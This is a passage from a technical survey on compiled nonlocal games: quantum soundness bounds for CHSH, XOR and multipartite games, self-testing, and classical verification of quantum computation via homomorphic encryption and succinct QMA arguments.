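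Arora and colleagues solve this with an "oblivious pad". The device disguises its state again with fresh random bits that it can't read, and the verifier then reveals the combined disguise. An honest quantum device can remove this disguise and continue, while a classical prover learns nothing useful about the encrypted question. The construction relies on LWE and the quantum random oracle model. It needs only four messages however many measurements each set contains, so it also gives four-message tests for nonlocal games with k players, for which the KLVY compiler needs 2k messages.

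### Experiments

With Mahadev's scheme, the compiled CHSH game needs 3p qubits plus a small constant, where p is the combined length of an input and an output of the claw-free function. If the input and output are each 1,000 bits long, the device needs about 6,000 qubits. Nobody seems to have published results from running a compiled game on quantum hardware, although researchers have run related tests on small machines.

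The closest experiment is by Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Protocols for Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage*. They ran two interactive tests, one based on LWE and one on factoring, on a quantum computer with a chain of 15 trapped ions. Both tests require the device to measure some qubits and keep the rest intact for a later challenge, as a compiled game would. This is difficult because the light scattered by one ion during a measurement can destroy the states of its neighbours, so they split the chain and moved the pieces apart before each measurement.

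*Experimental Implementation of an Efficient Test of Quantumness* (2022) describes a test without interaction on 11 qubits of an ion-trap machine. The 2024 journal version reports a success rate well above the classical bound. But an ordinary computer can easily simulate 11 qubits and can find matching inputs of such a small claw-free function by trying them all. Experiments of this size show that the procedure works, but not that the device can do anything a classical computer can't.

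Larger experiments have used other kinds of test. *Quantum–Classical Separation in Bounded-Resource Tasks Arising from Measurement Contextuality* (Google Quantum AI, 2025) reported success rates above the classical limits for the magic square game and other contextuality tasks on a superconducting processor. As the title indicates, the comparison is with classical devices of bounded resources, not with every efficient classical computer. In 2026, researchers ran a game called complement sampling on up to 55 qubits of Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, according to ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*. The game's answers are easy to check, and its classical limit does not depend on assuming that certain computations are hard.

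## How much a cheating quantum prover can gain in a compiled game

Kalai and colleagues proved two bounds for the KLVY compiler, which cover honest quantum devices and classical provers but not dishonest quantum devices. Their results did not rule out that a dishonest quantum device could win the compiled CHSH game every time, as no-signalling players can.

A client who wants to infer from the score what the device did needs quantum soundness, which means that no efficient quantum prover can score noticeably more in the compiled game than separated quantum players can in the original. A test of quantumness does not need this property, because every quantum device is supposed to pass it.

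### Why the earlier proofs do not carry over

The proof for classical provers relies on copying the prover's memory, which is impossible for a quantum prover. Rewinding the prover fails too, because measuring one answer generally disturbs its state.

Proofs about separated quantum players rely on Alice and Bob acting on different systems, so that nothing Alice does after her measurement can affect Bob's results. In the compiled game, one device gives both answers. After its first answer, it can transform its entire state in a way that depends on both ciphertexts, and it can keep both in memory. Natarajan and Zhang (2023), in *Bounding the Quantum Value of Compiled Nonlocal Games*, therefore describe the first round by operators that combine a measurement with an arbitrary transformation afterwards. They do not assume that these operators commute with the second-round measurements (that is,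 that applying them in either order gives the same result).

The proof can still use the encryption. No efficient experiment on the device's state after the first answer can reveal Alice's question x.

### The limit for CHSH

We write the answers as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Let B₀ and B₁ be the observables that the device measures in the second round when y is 0 or 1. An observable is an operator whose average in a given state is the average measurement result. Since the only results are +1 and −1, B₀² = B₁² = 1, but B₀B₁ may differ from B₁B₀.

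For each pair of questions, the correlation is the probability that the answers agree minus the probability that they differ. Let S be the sum of the correlations for the other three pairs minus the correlation for the pair (1, 1). The winning probability is then 1/2 + S/8. Always answering +1 gives S = 2 and a winning probability of 3/4, while winning with certainty would require S = 4.

If a is Alice's decrypted answer, the runs with x = 0 contribute the average of a(B₀ + B₁) to S, and the runs with x = 1 contribute the average of a(B₀ − B₁). The square of an average never exceeds the average of the square, and a² = 1, so

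(average of a(B₀ + B₁))² ≤ average of (B₀ + B₁)² = 2 + t₀

(average of a(B₀ − B₁))² ≤ average of (B₀ − B₁)² = 2 − t₁

Here t₀ is the average of B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ when the hidden question is 0, and t₁ is the same average when it is 1. Therefore

S ≤ √(2 + t₀) + √(2 − t₁).

These averages measure how similar the two second-round measurements are. They equal 2 if the measurements always give the same answer and −2 if they always give opposite answers. A device with t₀ = 2 and t₁ = −2 could reach S = 4, but the similarity of its measurements would depend on the hidden question. Encryption forces t₀ and t₁ to be nearly equal. If we write t for both, the bound becomes √(2 + t) + √(2 − t). The table shows the bound's value for a device that measures a single qubit at two different angles.

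| Angle between the measurements | t | Limit on S | Limit on the winning probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | 0.750 |
| 30° | 1 | 2.732 | 0.842 |
| 45° | 0 | 2.828 | 0.854 |
| 60° | −1 | 2.732 | 0.842 |
| 90° | −2 | 2 | 0.750 |

The square of the bound is 4 + 2√(4 − t²), which has its largest value, 8, at t = 0. So S is at most 2√2, whether or not the device uses a single qubit, and the winning probability is at most 1/2 + √2/4, or about 0.854. Separated quantum players have the same limit.

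### Estimating t without measuring twice

The argument works only if an efficient experiment can detect a difference between t₀ and t₁, because otherwise the encryption would not have to keep them equal. Until someone reads the answer, the device's second round is a reversible circuit. An attacker can therefore run the circuit for y = 0, flip the sign of the part of the state where the answer is −1, and run the circuit backwards. This applies B₀ to the state as an operation, and the attacker can do the same with B₁. Measuring B₀ and then B₁ would not work, because the first measurement disturbs the state.

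A short test then distinguishes the two hidden questions:

1. The attacker gives the device an encryption of the unknown x and lets it produce its first answer.
2. It prepares an extra qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1.
3. It applies B₀ to the device's state if the extra qubit is 0 and B₁ if it is 1, keeping both possibilities in superposition.
4. It measures whether the extra qubit is still in its original superposition.

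The answer is yes with probability (2 + t)/4. Natarajan and Zhang use such circuits with a general procedure for estimating the average of an operator. This procedure also handles the more complicated expressions in their later proofs.

Suppose a device wins 90% of its compiled games, so S = 3.2. For any numbers u and v, (u + v)² is at most 2(u² + v²), so S² ≤ 2(4 + t₀ − t₁), and t₀ − t₁ is at least 1.12. The test then gives "yes" at least 28 percentage points more often when x = 0 than when x = 1. An attacker who guesses x from the result is right at least 64% of the time.

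If the encryption is secure, no efficient device can win with probability more than negligibly above 0.854. The encryption must withstand quantum attacks because the attacker runs a quantum device.

### Sums of squares

Natarajan and Zhang also gave a second proof that extends more easily to other games. For separated players with observables A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁, the standard proof of the quantum limit rewrites the gap between 2√2 and S as the average of

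(1/√2) · [(A₀ − (B₀ + B₁)/√2)² + (A₁ − (B₀ − B₁)/√2)²].

The average of a square cannot be negative, so S cannot exceed 2√2. The formula follows from multiplying out the squares because Alice's observables commute with Bob's, but in the compiled game they need not commute.

Natarajan and Zhang keep the formula but replace each product with a number obtained from the protocol. For example, A₀B₀ becomes the correlation between the decrypted answer a and the answer b when both questions are 0. The first square becomes the average of (a − b)² in an experiment with x = 0, where b is now the result of measuring (B₀ + B₁)/√2 on the state left after the first answer. The second square comes from a similar experiment with x = 1. Multiplying out the squares produces B₀B₁ + B₁B₀ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These two terms cancel up to a negligible error because the encryption keeps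 t₀ and t₁ nearly equal.

This translation works because each square contains only one of Alice's observables. A square containing A₀ + A₁ would correspond to an experiment in which the device answers both hidden questions from the same state, which never happens in the protocol. An attacker could not easily construct such an experiment either, because combining the two results would require the secret key.

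### XOR games and variants of CHSH

In an XOR game, each answer is one bit and winning depends only on the questions and the XOR of the answers. Examples include CHSH and two-colouring a ring of three points. *Quantum bounds for compiled XOR games and d-outcome CHSH games* (Baroni, Vu and colleagues, 2024) proved that the compiler preserves the quantum value of every XOR game. A cheating quantum prover therefore wins the compiled ring game with probability at most 0.933, up to a negligible error.

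Their proof uses Tsirelson's result that in an optimal strategy, each of Alice's observables acts on the shared state like a fixed weighted sum of Bob's. For example, in CHSH, A₀ acts like (B₀ + B₁)/√2. They use these weights to write the gap between the quantum limit and the score as a sum of squares of the form (Aₓ − weighted sum of Bob's observables)², plus a non-negative expression that involves only Bob's observables. Each square contains one of Alice's observables, so the translation works for the whole class.

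Cui, Malavolta, Mehta and colleagues independently proved the same limit for XOR games in 2024. Baroni and colleagues note that the 2024 work also covers the magic square game and XOR games repeated in parallel. Separated quantum players gain nothing by coordinating their answers across several copies of an XOR game, so with two copies of CHSH, their best chance of winning both copies is 0.854², or about 0.729.

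Two variants of CHSH required separate proofs. In d-outcome CHSH games, each answer can take d values instead of two. These games are not repetitions of XOR games, but Baroni, Vu and colleagues showed that compilation preserves their quantum limit too. In tilted CHSH games, the players get an extra β if Alice answers +1 to question 0 and lose β if she answers −1. With β = 1, the best score is 3 for classical players and √10, about 3.16, for quantum players. The best quantum strategy uses two qubits that are only partly entangled. Mehta, Paddock and Wooltorton extended quantum soundness to tilted CHSH games in 2024 and used them for self-testing, which means inferring a device's measurements from its score.

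Each of these proofs requires finding a sum of squares for the specific game. In 2024 there was no reason to expect that every game had one of the necessary form.

### From a sequence of measurements to two players

*A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (Kulpe, Malavolta and colleagues, 2024) avoids sums of squares by turning the device's strategy into a strategy for two players. Let σ(x, a) be the device's state after it receives an encryption of x and returns an encryption of a, multiplied by the probability of a. Summing over a gives σ(x), the device's state as described by someone who doesn't know a.

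Suppose first that σ(x) were exactly the same state σ for every x. Two separated players could then reproduce the strategy. They share an entangled state in which Bob's part, taken alone, is σ. On her part, Alice makes a measurement with the operators

A(a | x) = σ^(−1/2) · σ(x, a) · σ^(−1/2)

up to a change of basis and a transposition. These operators add up to 1, as the operators of a measurement must, because the σ(x, a) add up to σ. When Alice gets the answer a, Bob's part is left in the state that the device would have had. Bob then makes the device's second measurement. In the honest CHSH strategy, σ is half the identity matrix for both values of x, so Alice's operators are simply projections onto the four possible angles of Bob's qubit.

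With a real encryption scheme, σ(0) and σ(1) may be completely different states, because the device can keep the ciphertext and someone with unlimited time could decrypt it. Only efficient experiments are guaranteed to give nearly the same results on both, so there is no common σ to put into the formula.

Kulpe and colleagues therefore record only quantities that efficient experiments can estimate. For each x and a, these are the averages, in the state σ(x, a), of Bob's measurement operators and of all their products, such as B₀B₁ and B₀B₁B₀. Circuits like the one for estimating t can estimate each average, so the encryption makes each average, when summed over a, nearly independent of x.

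Each key length gives one such list, and every entry lies within fixed limits, so there is an infinite sequence of increasing key lengths along which every entry converges. Any remaining dependence on x vanishes in the limit. A standard construction from operator algebra then gives a space of states and measurements for Bob whose averages are exactly these limits. Another theorem generalises the division by σ in the formula above to give operators for Alice that commute with all of Bob's.

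The result is a commuting-operator strategy. Alice and Bob act on a single system instead of one part each, and the probabilities of their answers are

P(a, b | x, y) = ⟨ψ| A(a|x) · B(b|y) |ψ⟩, with A(a|x) · B(b|y) = B(b|y) · A(a|x).

The commuting-operator value of a game is the best winning probability for strategies of this kind. Kulpe and colleagues proved that for every two-player game, every efficient quantum strategy and every constant δ > 0, the strategy wins the compiled game with probability below the commuting-operator value plus δ once the keys are long enough.

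### Which quantum value is the true limit

In a finite-dimensional system, commuting operators can always be separated into operators on two distinct parts, so the commuting-operator model gives the same probabilities as the usual one. This can fail in infinite dimensions. The device is finite-dimensional for each key length, but its dimension can grow without bound as the keys get longer, so the limiting strategy may need infinitely many dimensions. The theorem therefore refers to the commuting-operator value, which is at least as large as the ordinary quantum value and strictly larger for some games. The two values are equal for XOR games.

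Kulpe and colleagues left open which of the two values is the limit for compiled games in general. Nobody knows how to compile a commuting-operator strategy that has no equivalent on two separate parts, which suggests that the ordinary quantum value may be the limit. But Ozawa showed that finite-dimensional strategies in which Alice's and Bob's operators only approximately commute can approach any commuting-operator strategy. Strategies for compiled games also satisfy their separation condition only approximately, so the higher value might still be achievable.

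### How quickly the excess disappears

The limit theorem does not help a client choose a key length. It would still hold if a cheating device could exceed the limit by 1/log₂ λ, for example. That excess is 0.1 for λ = 1,024 and falls below 0.01 only when λ exceeds 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem also does not show how the key length must grow with the problem, which is needed for protocols that use larger games for larger problems.

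Two papers from July 2025 use the Navascués–Pironio–Acín (NPA) hierarchy to derive a rate for many games. The hierarchy is a sequence of semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems that a computer can solve efficiently for a given size. At level n, the unknowns are the averages of products of measurement operators, arranged in a matrix whose rows and columns stand for products of up to n operators. The program maximises the score over matrices that satisfy the known equations and assign no square a negative average. Every quantum strategy provides such a matrix, so the maximum is an upper bound on the game's value. The bounds fall towards the commuting-operator value as n increases. For XOR games, level 1 gives the exact value.

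In *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games* (2025), Klep, Paddock and colleagues adapted the hierarchy to a device that answers in sequence. They use a separate matrix for each of Alice's question-answer pairs (x, a) and include only products of Bob's operators. Summing the matrices over her answers a must give the same total for every question x. At level 2, CHSH takes four matrices with five rows each, for the products 1, B₀, B₁, B₀B₁ and B₁B₀.

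A cheating device meets the condition on the totals only approximately. Because a fixed level involves finitely many products, one negligible number bounds all the errors. Klep and colleagues split the device's matrices into a part that satisfies the condition exactly and a remainder with a negligible effect on the score. They obtain

score ≤ commuting-operator value + ε(n) + negligible error,

where ε(n) is the gap between the level-n bound and the commuting-operator value. If ε(n) is 0 at some finite level, the device can exceed the commuting-operator value by at most a negligible amount. This happens at level 2 for CHSH and all other XOR games.

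The limit is the ordinary quantum value if the program also has a "flat" optimal solution, one whose matrices do not increase in rank from one level to the next. Such a solution corresponds to a finite-dimensional strategy. The CHSH game has a flat optimal solution at level 3.

Cui, Falor and colleagues (2025), in *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games*, built a hierarchy that searches only for sums of squares that remain valid when translated to compiled games, and proved that its bounds also converge to the commuting-operator value. If the standard hierarchy finds a game's exact value at level 1, their method converts the proof into one for the compiled game. XOR games were the only interesting examples of such games they knew of. For a version of CHSH with three answers, which needs level 2, the previously known sum did not have the right form, and they found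 a suitable one by hand.

### More than two players

In a three-player game, the device prepares a state in the first round and measures one in the last. In the middle round it does both, taking a question and a state and producing an answer and a changed state. Examining only the state that reaches the last player is therefore not enough to bound how much the device can gain. For example, if the first two players shared a PR box and the third held an unrelated qubit, the qubit would reveal nothing about anyone's question, but the correlation between the first two players' answers would exceed the quantum limit.

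Baroni, Leichtle and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games*, therefore require that the middle operation itself, when its answer is ignored, affect any given state in the same way whatever the question. They proved that encryption enforces this condition approximately, and that the operations of any number of players become commuting operators in the limit of long keys. The commuting-operator value is therefore the limiting bound for every game.

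Two months later, *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (Baroni, Klep and colleagues, 2025) combined this description with a new version of the NPA hierarchy. The two-player version doesn't extend directly because it discards averages that describe the effect of the middle rounds. The new version gives the same kind of bound as for two players, and the excess is negligible whenever the hierarchy reaches the game's value at a finite level.

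| Game | Limit for an efficient quantum prover | Excess above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.854 | Negligible |
| Other XOR games, d-outcome CHSH, tilted CHSH | Quantum value | Negligible |
| Any game with a flat optimal solution at a finite level | Quantum value | Negligible |
| Any game whose hierarchy reaches the commuting-operator value at a finite level | Commuting-operator value | Negligible |
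| All other games | Commuting-operator value | Tends to 0 at an unknown rate |

"Negligible" still does not give a number for a particular key length. Klep and colleagues point out that getting one would require an explicit bound on how well an attacker with given resources can distinguish ciphertexts, and following that bound through the proof. For CHSH, this is easy with the four-step test described above. If changing x changes the probability of any test result by at most δ, the device's winning probability can exceed 0.854 by at most about 0.18δ. For δ equal to one in a million, the excess is below one in five million. The difficult part is justifying a value of δ for the chosen keys, which depends on how hard LWE is in practice.

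### Games whose values no algorithm can compute

A computer can bound a game's quantum value from below by trying larger and larger finite-dimensional strategies, and from above by solving successive levels of the NPA hierarchy. The lower bounds rise to the quantum value, and the upper bounds fall to the commuting-operator value. If these two values were always equal, the computer could approximate the quantum value to any desired precision by continuing until the bounds were close enough.

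In 2020, Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved the theorem MIP\* = RE, which rules this out. It implies that no algorithm can tell whether a game's quantum value is 1 or at most 1/2, even when one of these is guaranteed. So the quantum and commuting-operator values must differ for some game. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) extends the undecidability result to commuting-operator values.

This limits what one can learn about key lengths from the hierarchy. No formula can take the description of any game and return a level at which ε(n) is below 0.1. If one existed, a computer could approximate the commuting-operator value of any game by solving a single semidefinite program, which the 2025 theorem rules out. One therefore has to study each game or family of games separately to find a level that is high enough.

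For some games, no finite level gives the exact value. *The NPA hierarchy does not always attain the commuting operator value* (2025) shows how to turn any computer program into a game whose commuting-operator value exceeds 1/2 if and only if the program halts. If every game had a level that gave the exact value, one could confirm that a program never halts by computing the bound at successive levels until it was 1/2 or less. No algorithm can do this for every program that runs forever. For games without an exact level, the error ε(n) in the theorem of Klep and colleagues is positive at every level, however long the keys are.

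None of this proves that a uniform rate is impossible, because the undecidability results concern the best strategies of any size, and an efficient prover can carry out only strategies of limited size. Klep and colleagues leave open whether the excess is negligible for every two-player game.

### What a high score certifies

A game is a self-test if only one strategy reaches the best score, apart from differences that have no observable effect. For separated players, a near-optimal score in CHSH certifies both players' measurements and the entangled pair they share. In the compiled game, the guarantee covers the prover's second-round measurements.

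Natarajan and Zhang proved that if a device wins compiled CHSH with probability 0.854 − ε, the average of (B₀B₁ + B₁B₀)² is at most about 136ε, plus a negligible amount. An average of 0 means that the two measurements, B₀ and B₁, anti-commute, which certifies a qubit. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.136, so if the device measures a single qubit, its two measurements are between about 40° and 50° apart. The average can never exceed 4, so the bound excludes nothing once ε reaches 0.03. An 82% win rate therefore shows that a device is quantum, but this bound doesn't restrict its measurements.

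The average is over the states the device holds after its first answer. The device's measurements could behave differently on states that never occur in the protocol.

A simpler game can certify that two measurements commute. The device first sends two bits, then receives a random y and must repeat the bit that y selects. If it wins with probability 1 − ε, the average squared size of B₀B₁ − B₁B₀ is at most 128ε. This test needs no encryption because Alice receives no question.

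Baroni and colleagues showed that for every pair of measurements on a qubit, there is a compiled XOR game in which a near-optimal score certifies that pair. They also gave a compiled game that certifies three mutually anti-commuting measurements, which are enough to determine an unknown qubit state when repeated.

Kulpe and colleagues proved a version for general two-player games in the limit of long keys. If a game is a self-test for commuting-operator strategies and a device's score approaches the commuting-operator value as the key grows, the averages of all products of the device's second-round measurements approach those of the optimal strategy. According to Klep and colleagues, no general version yet tolerates small errors at a fixed key length.

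Much less is known about the encrypted round. Cui and colleagues list as an open problem whether a high score also certifies the operations the device performs under encryption, or the quantum state it started with.

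## Checking a quantum computer's work with compiled games

A high score in a compiled game shows that a remote machine is quantum and restricts the measurements it can be making, but a customer who rents a quantum computer mainly wants to know whether its answer is correct. Sometimes this is easy to check. If the machine has factored a large number, the customer can multiply the factors. But for some problems in BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently, there is no known certificate that an ordinary computer could use to check the answer, and simulating the machine would generally take far too long.

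In 2004 Gottesman asked whether a quantum machine could convince a customer who has no quantum equipment that its results are correct. Mahadev gave the first solution for a single device in 2018. Her protocol uses trapdoor claw-free functions to make the device measure its qubits in bases that the verifier chooses, and it relies on a property of these functions that cryptographers can get only from LWE. Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani had already solved the problem for two separated, entangled provers in 2013. The KLVY compiler offers a way to turn such two-prover solutions into protocols for one device.

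### Turning the computation into an energy

Natarajan and Zhang built such a protocol in 2023. They start from a standard translation of a quantum computation into a Hamiltonian, the operator that gives the energy of a system of n qubits. Here the Hamiltonian is a weighted list of terms, each specifying two qubits and a basis, either X or Z. These bases are two ways of measuring a qubit, at angles 45° apart. A term's value is +1 if measuring both qubits in its basis gives the same result and −1 if the results differ. The energy of a state is the weighted average of these values, so it lies between −1 and 1.

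The translation ensures that the lowest possible energy is at most α if the answer to the original problem is yes, and at least a larger number β if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, an honest device can prepare a low-energy state by running the computation. Physicists call this state a history state because it contains every step of the computation in superposition.

The verifier therefore needs an estimate of the energy, but the machine may make up its measurement results. Take three qubits and two terms of equal weight, one comparing qubits 1 and 2 in the X basis and the other comparing qubits 2 and 3 in the Z basis. No state has an energy below −1/√2, about −0.707, because the two terms require incompatible measurements of qubit 2. A machine that makes up its results can report two differing bits for each term, giving an energy of −1. The verifier must therefore check that the reported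 bits come from measurements of real qubits.

### Three tests that look the same to Bob

In the two-player game, Alice and Bob share n entangled pairs of qubits. Bob's question is one bit, which determines whether he measures all his qubits in the X basis or all in the Z basis, and he returns the n results. Alice's question selects one of three tests, and for two of them it also contains n-bit strings a and b. Let Z(a) be the XOR of Bob's Z results at the positions marked by a, and X(b) the XOR of his X results at the positions marked by b. On real qubits, the measurements of Z(a) and X(b) anti-commute if a and b mark an odd number of positions in common, and commute otherwise.

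| Test | Alice's question | What an honest Alice does | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | a and b with an odd overlap, and a bit x | Makes one of two CHSH measurements, depending on x | The CHSH rule, with Z(a) or X(b) as Bob's answer |
| Commutation | a and b with an even overlap | Measures both Z(a) and X(b) on her own qubits | Alice's result for Bob's basis equals his |
| Energy | "Teleport" | Teleports the history state onto Bob's qubits and returns 2n correction bits | If Bob used the basis of a randomly drawn term, his corrected results for its two qubits differ |

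In the compiled version, the verifier encrypts Alice's question, padded so that all three kinds have the same length, and sends Bob's bit unencrypted.

In the three-qubit example, suppose a marks qubits 2 and 3 and b marks qubits 1 and 2. They overlap only in qubit 2, so the verifier plays CHSH, and a score near 0.854 certifies that Z(a) and X(b) anti-commute. The verifier doesn't need to test that combining the results of Z(a) and Z(a′) always gives the result of Z(a XOR a′), because Bob reports all his Z results from one measurement. The same is true of X. Natarajan and Zhang use these relations to construct an n-qubit state whose energy is close to the one the verifier measures, so if every state has an energy of at least β, the measured energy cannot be much lower than β.

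Teleportation moves a quantum state onto the other halves of shared entangled pairs but leaves some of the qubits flipped, and the 2n correction bits record these flips. The device has these bits only in encrypted form, and the verifier decrypts them to correct Bob's results. Suppose a term compares qubits 2 and 4 in the Z basis, Bob reports 0111, and the correction bits for the Z results are 0001. Bob's bits for qubits 2 and 4 are both 1, but the correction changes the bit for qubit 4 to 0. The two bits then differ, so the verifier accepts.

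With teleportation, Bob's question is a random choice between X and Z in every test, so a device that measured honestly in the first two tests and differently in the third would let an attacker tell encryptions of Alice's questions apart. Asking Bob to prepare the history state and measure it would be simpler, but he would then know that he was in the energy test and could invent his results.

### The gap between honest and cheating scores

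A device could still score slightly lower in the first two tests to get a better result in the energy test. Natarajan and Zhang therefore run the energy test only with a small probability κ, and each of the others with probability (1 − κ)/2. A device that loses much more than κ in the first two tests cannot recover the loss in the energy test. A shortfall of ε in the first two tests can distort the measured energy by an amount proportional to √ε, so the distortion is at most proportional to √κ. This distortion must be smaller than β − α, so κ must be proportional to (β − α)².

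The gap between the best honest score and the best cheating score is κ(β − α)/8, which is proportional to the cube of β − α. If β − α were 0.1 and κ were 0.01, the gap would be 1/8,000, but the constants in the proof require a much smaller κ. The number of runs needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so halving β − α multiplies the number of runs by 64. In the known translations, β − α shrinks polynomially as the computation gets longer.

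The total is still polynomial, so the protocol achieves the same result as Mahadev's. Its soundness proof relies only on quantum homomorphic encryption and doesn't need the special property of claw-free functions. The proof closely follows the one for separated provers. The protocol also covers QMA, the quantum analogue of NP, in which the witness for a true statement is a quantum state. For QMA, the prover needs many copies of the witness, because measuring a copy destroys it.

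### Succinct arguments for QMA

The verifier in this protocol must read answers as long as the number of qubits. Metger, Natarajan and Zhang (2024), in *Succinct arguments for QMA from standard assumptions via compiled nonlocal games*, shortened the whole exchange. For an N-bit statement whose witness takes a quantum circuit of size T to check, the messages have total length polylog(N) · poly(λ). The verifier's running time is N, up to logarithmic factors, plus a polynomial in log T and λ. The protocol has a constant number of rounds and a constant gap between the scores of honest and cheating provers.

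Bartusek and colleagues constructed a succinct argument for QMA in 2022, but they needed indistinguishability obfuscation that withstands quantum attacks, which nobody knew how to build from standard assumptions. They started from Mahadev's protocol, which uses a separate public key for each qubit of the witness, and used obfuscation to compress the keys. A compiled game needs only one key regardless of the number of qubits, so Metger and colleagues could drop the obfuscation. They assume quantum homomorphic encryption and collapsing hash functions (the quantum counterpart of collision-resistant ones), both of which follow from LWE.

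They also had to shorten Alice's questions, since a and b have one bit for each qubit. Following de la Salle, they draw both strings from a small-bias set, a fixed collection of polynomially many strings in which the XOR of any chosen positions is 0 about as often as it is 1. If the set for a million qubits has a trillion members, the verifier can specify one with 40 bits instead of a million. Bob's measurements obey the XOR rule exactly, so relations that hold on average over the set also hold on average over all strings, even though the set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

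Polynomially many repetitions would make the communication long again, so the gap had to be constant from the start. Metger and colleagues achieve this by checking many copies of the witness in parallel. Some terms of the new Hamiltonian require X measurements on some qubits and Z measurements on others, so two questions for Bob are no longer enough. A pseudorandom generator reduces the number of combinations so that the verifier can specify one in a short message. The verifier also uses Alice's answers to check that Bob's mixed measurements are consistent with his all-X and all-Z measurements.

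Bob's answers are still long, so the protocol uses Kilian's method, in which the device sends a short hash of its answer and then proves that the hashed answer would pass. Shortening the answers is harder with separated entangled provers. The single-prover argument for QMA is succinct, but in 2024 nobody knew of a succinct protocol for QMA with two efficient provers of this kind.

### Replacing homomorphic encryption

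Metger and colleagues expected that blind delegation could replace homomorphic encryption. In blind delegation, a classical client interacts with a quantum server to have it run a computation on an input the server cannot read. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (June 2026) uses blind delegation to construct the first succinct argument for QMA that does not rely on LWE.

The blind delegation protocol relies on oblivious state preparation, which leaves the server with a qubit in the X or Z basis without revealing which. Any trapdoor claw-free function is enough, even one without the property that Mahadev needed. Cryptographers can base oblivious state preparation on LWE, group actions, or the problem of deciding whether two lattices have the same shape.

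Blind delegation requires more rounds because the number of rounds grows with the depth of the delegated circuit. Earlier compiled protocols based on oblivious state preparation also had a very small gap, so the number of repetitions grew with the size of the witness. The new protocol starts from a simplified version of the 2024 game, which has a constant gap and a shallow circuit for Alice. It needs only poly(λ) rounds, regardless of the size of the witness.

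A second step shortens the messages, converting any T-round protocol into one with total communication T · poly(λ) while adding at most a chosen inverse-polynomial amount to the soundness error. The prover again shortens its messages by hashing them. The verifier's messages are harder to shorten because the prover must obtain a long string computed from a short secret seed without learning the seed.

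The solution is to give the prover a superposition of two possible seeds. The prover computes the long string for both, measures the seeds in a basis that erases them, then makes another measurement that leaves only one of the two strings. The verifier checks in randomly chosen runs that the prover followed these steps. No purely classical protocol can do this with short messages and the same security guarantee. The verifier still needs no quantum equipment, because it can use oblivious state preparation to create the superposition on the prover's machine.

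### Running the circuit gate by gate

Succinct arguments save the verifier work, but the quantum device still has to prepare and measure states for a Hamiltonian. For a circuit with g gates, Mahadev's protocol needs total resources of g³ · poly(λ), and g³ is 10¹⁸ for a million gates. Holler and Natarajan (September 2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games*, attribute the extra resources to the shrinking difference β − α. Their protocol doesn't use a Hamiltonian and needs only g · poly(λ, log g).

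It builds on a protocol by Broadbent in which the device runs the circuit itself on disguised data. In Broadbent's version, the verifier sends qubits, each in one of ten states that only the verifier knows. Some runs carry out the computation, while others are tests with predictable results, and the device cannot tell them apart. Holler and Natarajan replace the transmission of qubits with a compiled game:

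1. The verifier encrypts a list that assigns one of five bases to each qubit.
2. The device prepares entangled pairs, measures one half of each under encryption in the assigned basis, and returns the encrypted results.
3. Each remaining half is now in one of the ten states. The verifier can work out which from the basis and the decrypted result, but the device cannot.
4. The verifier and the device complete Broadbent's protocol with unencrypted classical messages.

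In most runs the verifier replaces step 4 with a self-test, which an honest device passes with probability about 0.976. If a device's pass probability is within ε of this value, its states are correct up to an error proportional to √ε, regardless of the number of qubits. An earlier method by Gheorghiu and Vidick prepares the qubits one at a time, and using it here would raise the total resource use to about g⁴. The self-test cannot exclude a device that replaces all its states and measurements with their complex conjugates, but this does not change the results the verifier sees.

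The table compares the single-device protocols. "Total" covers the work of both parties and their communication.

| Protocol | Cost | Rounds | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadev, 2018 | Total g³ · poly(λ) | 2 | LWE |
| Compiled energy test, 2023 | Total polynomial, with no stated exponent | 2 per run, polynomially many runs | Quantum homomorphic encryption |
| Succinct argument, 2024 | Communication polylog(N) · poly(λ) | Constant | Quantum homomorphic encryption, collapsing hash functions |
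| Succinct argument, June 2026 | Communication poly(λ) | poly(λ) | Oblivious state preparation, collapsing hash functions |
| Gate by gate, September 2026 | Total g · poly(λ, log g) | Proportional to circuit depth | LWE |

The bound in the last row is nearly linear in g only if LWE has sub-exponential security, because λ can then be polylogarithmic in g. With polynomial security, the bound is g^(1+δ) for any constant δ > 0.

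### The distance from present machines

Holler and Natarajan say their protocol is far from practical, mainly because the gap is small. In the runs that complete Broadbent's protocol, an honest device passes with probability at least 8/9, and a cheating device that holds the right states passes with probability at most 7/9. But these runs must be rare, for the same reason the energy test must be rare in the 2023 protocol.

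Suppose, for illustration, that a shortfall of one in a million in the self-test allowed an error of 1/18 in the states. By Holler and Natarajan's formulas, only about six runs in a million could then carry out Broadbent's protocol. The overall gap would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and their bound would require about 80 trillion runs. This number does not depend on the size of the circuit, but it multiplies the work needed for a single run. They expect a tighter analysis to improve the constants.

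The device also has to be large. A circuit on 100 qubits might have 1,000 Hadamard gates and 1,000 T gates, two of the basic quantum operations. The protocol replaces each Hadamard gate with a sequence that contains six T gates, for a total of 7,000 T gates. It needs one prepared qubit for each T gate and each of the original 100 qubits, or 7,100 in all, and each of the five bases must occur at least that many times in the random list. The device therefore needs at least 35,500 entangled pairs, or 71,000 qubits, plus extra qubits for homomorphic encryption. The complement-sampling experiment of 2026 used at most 55 qubits.

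### Checking where a prover is

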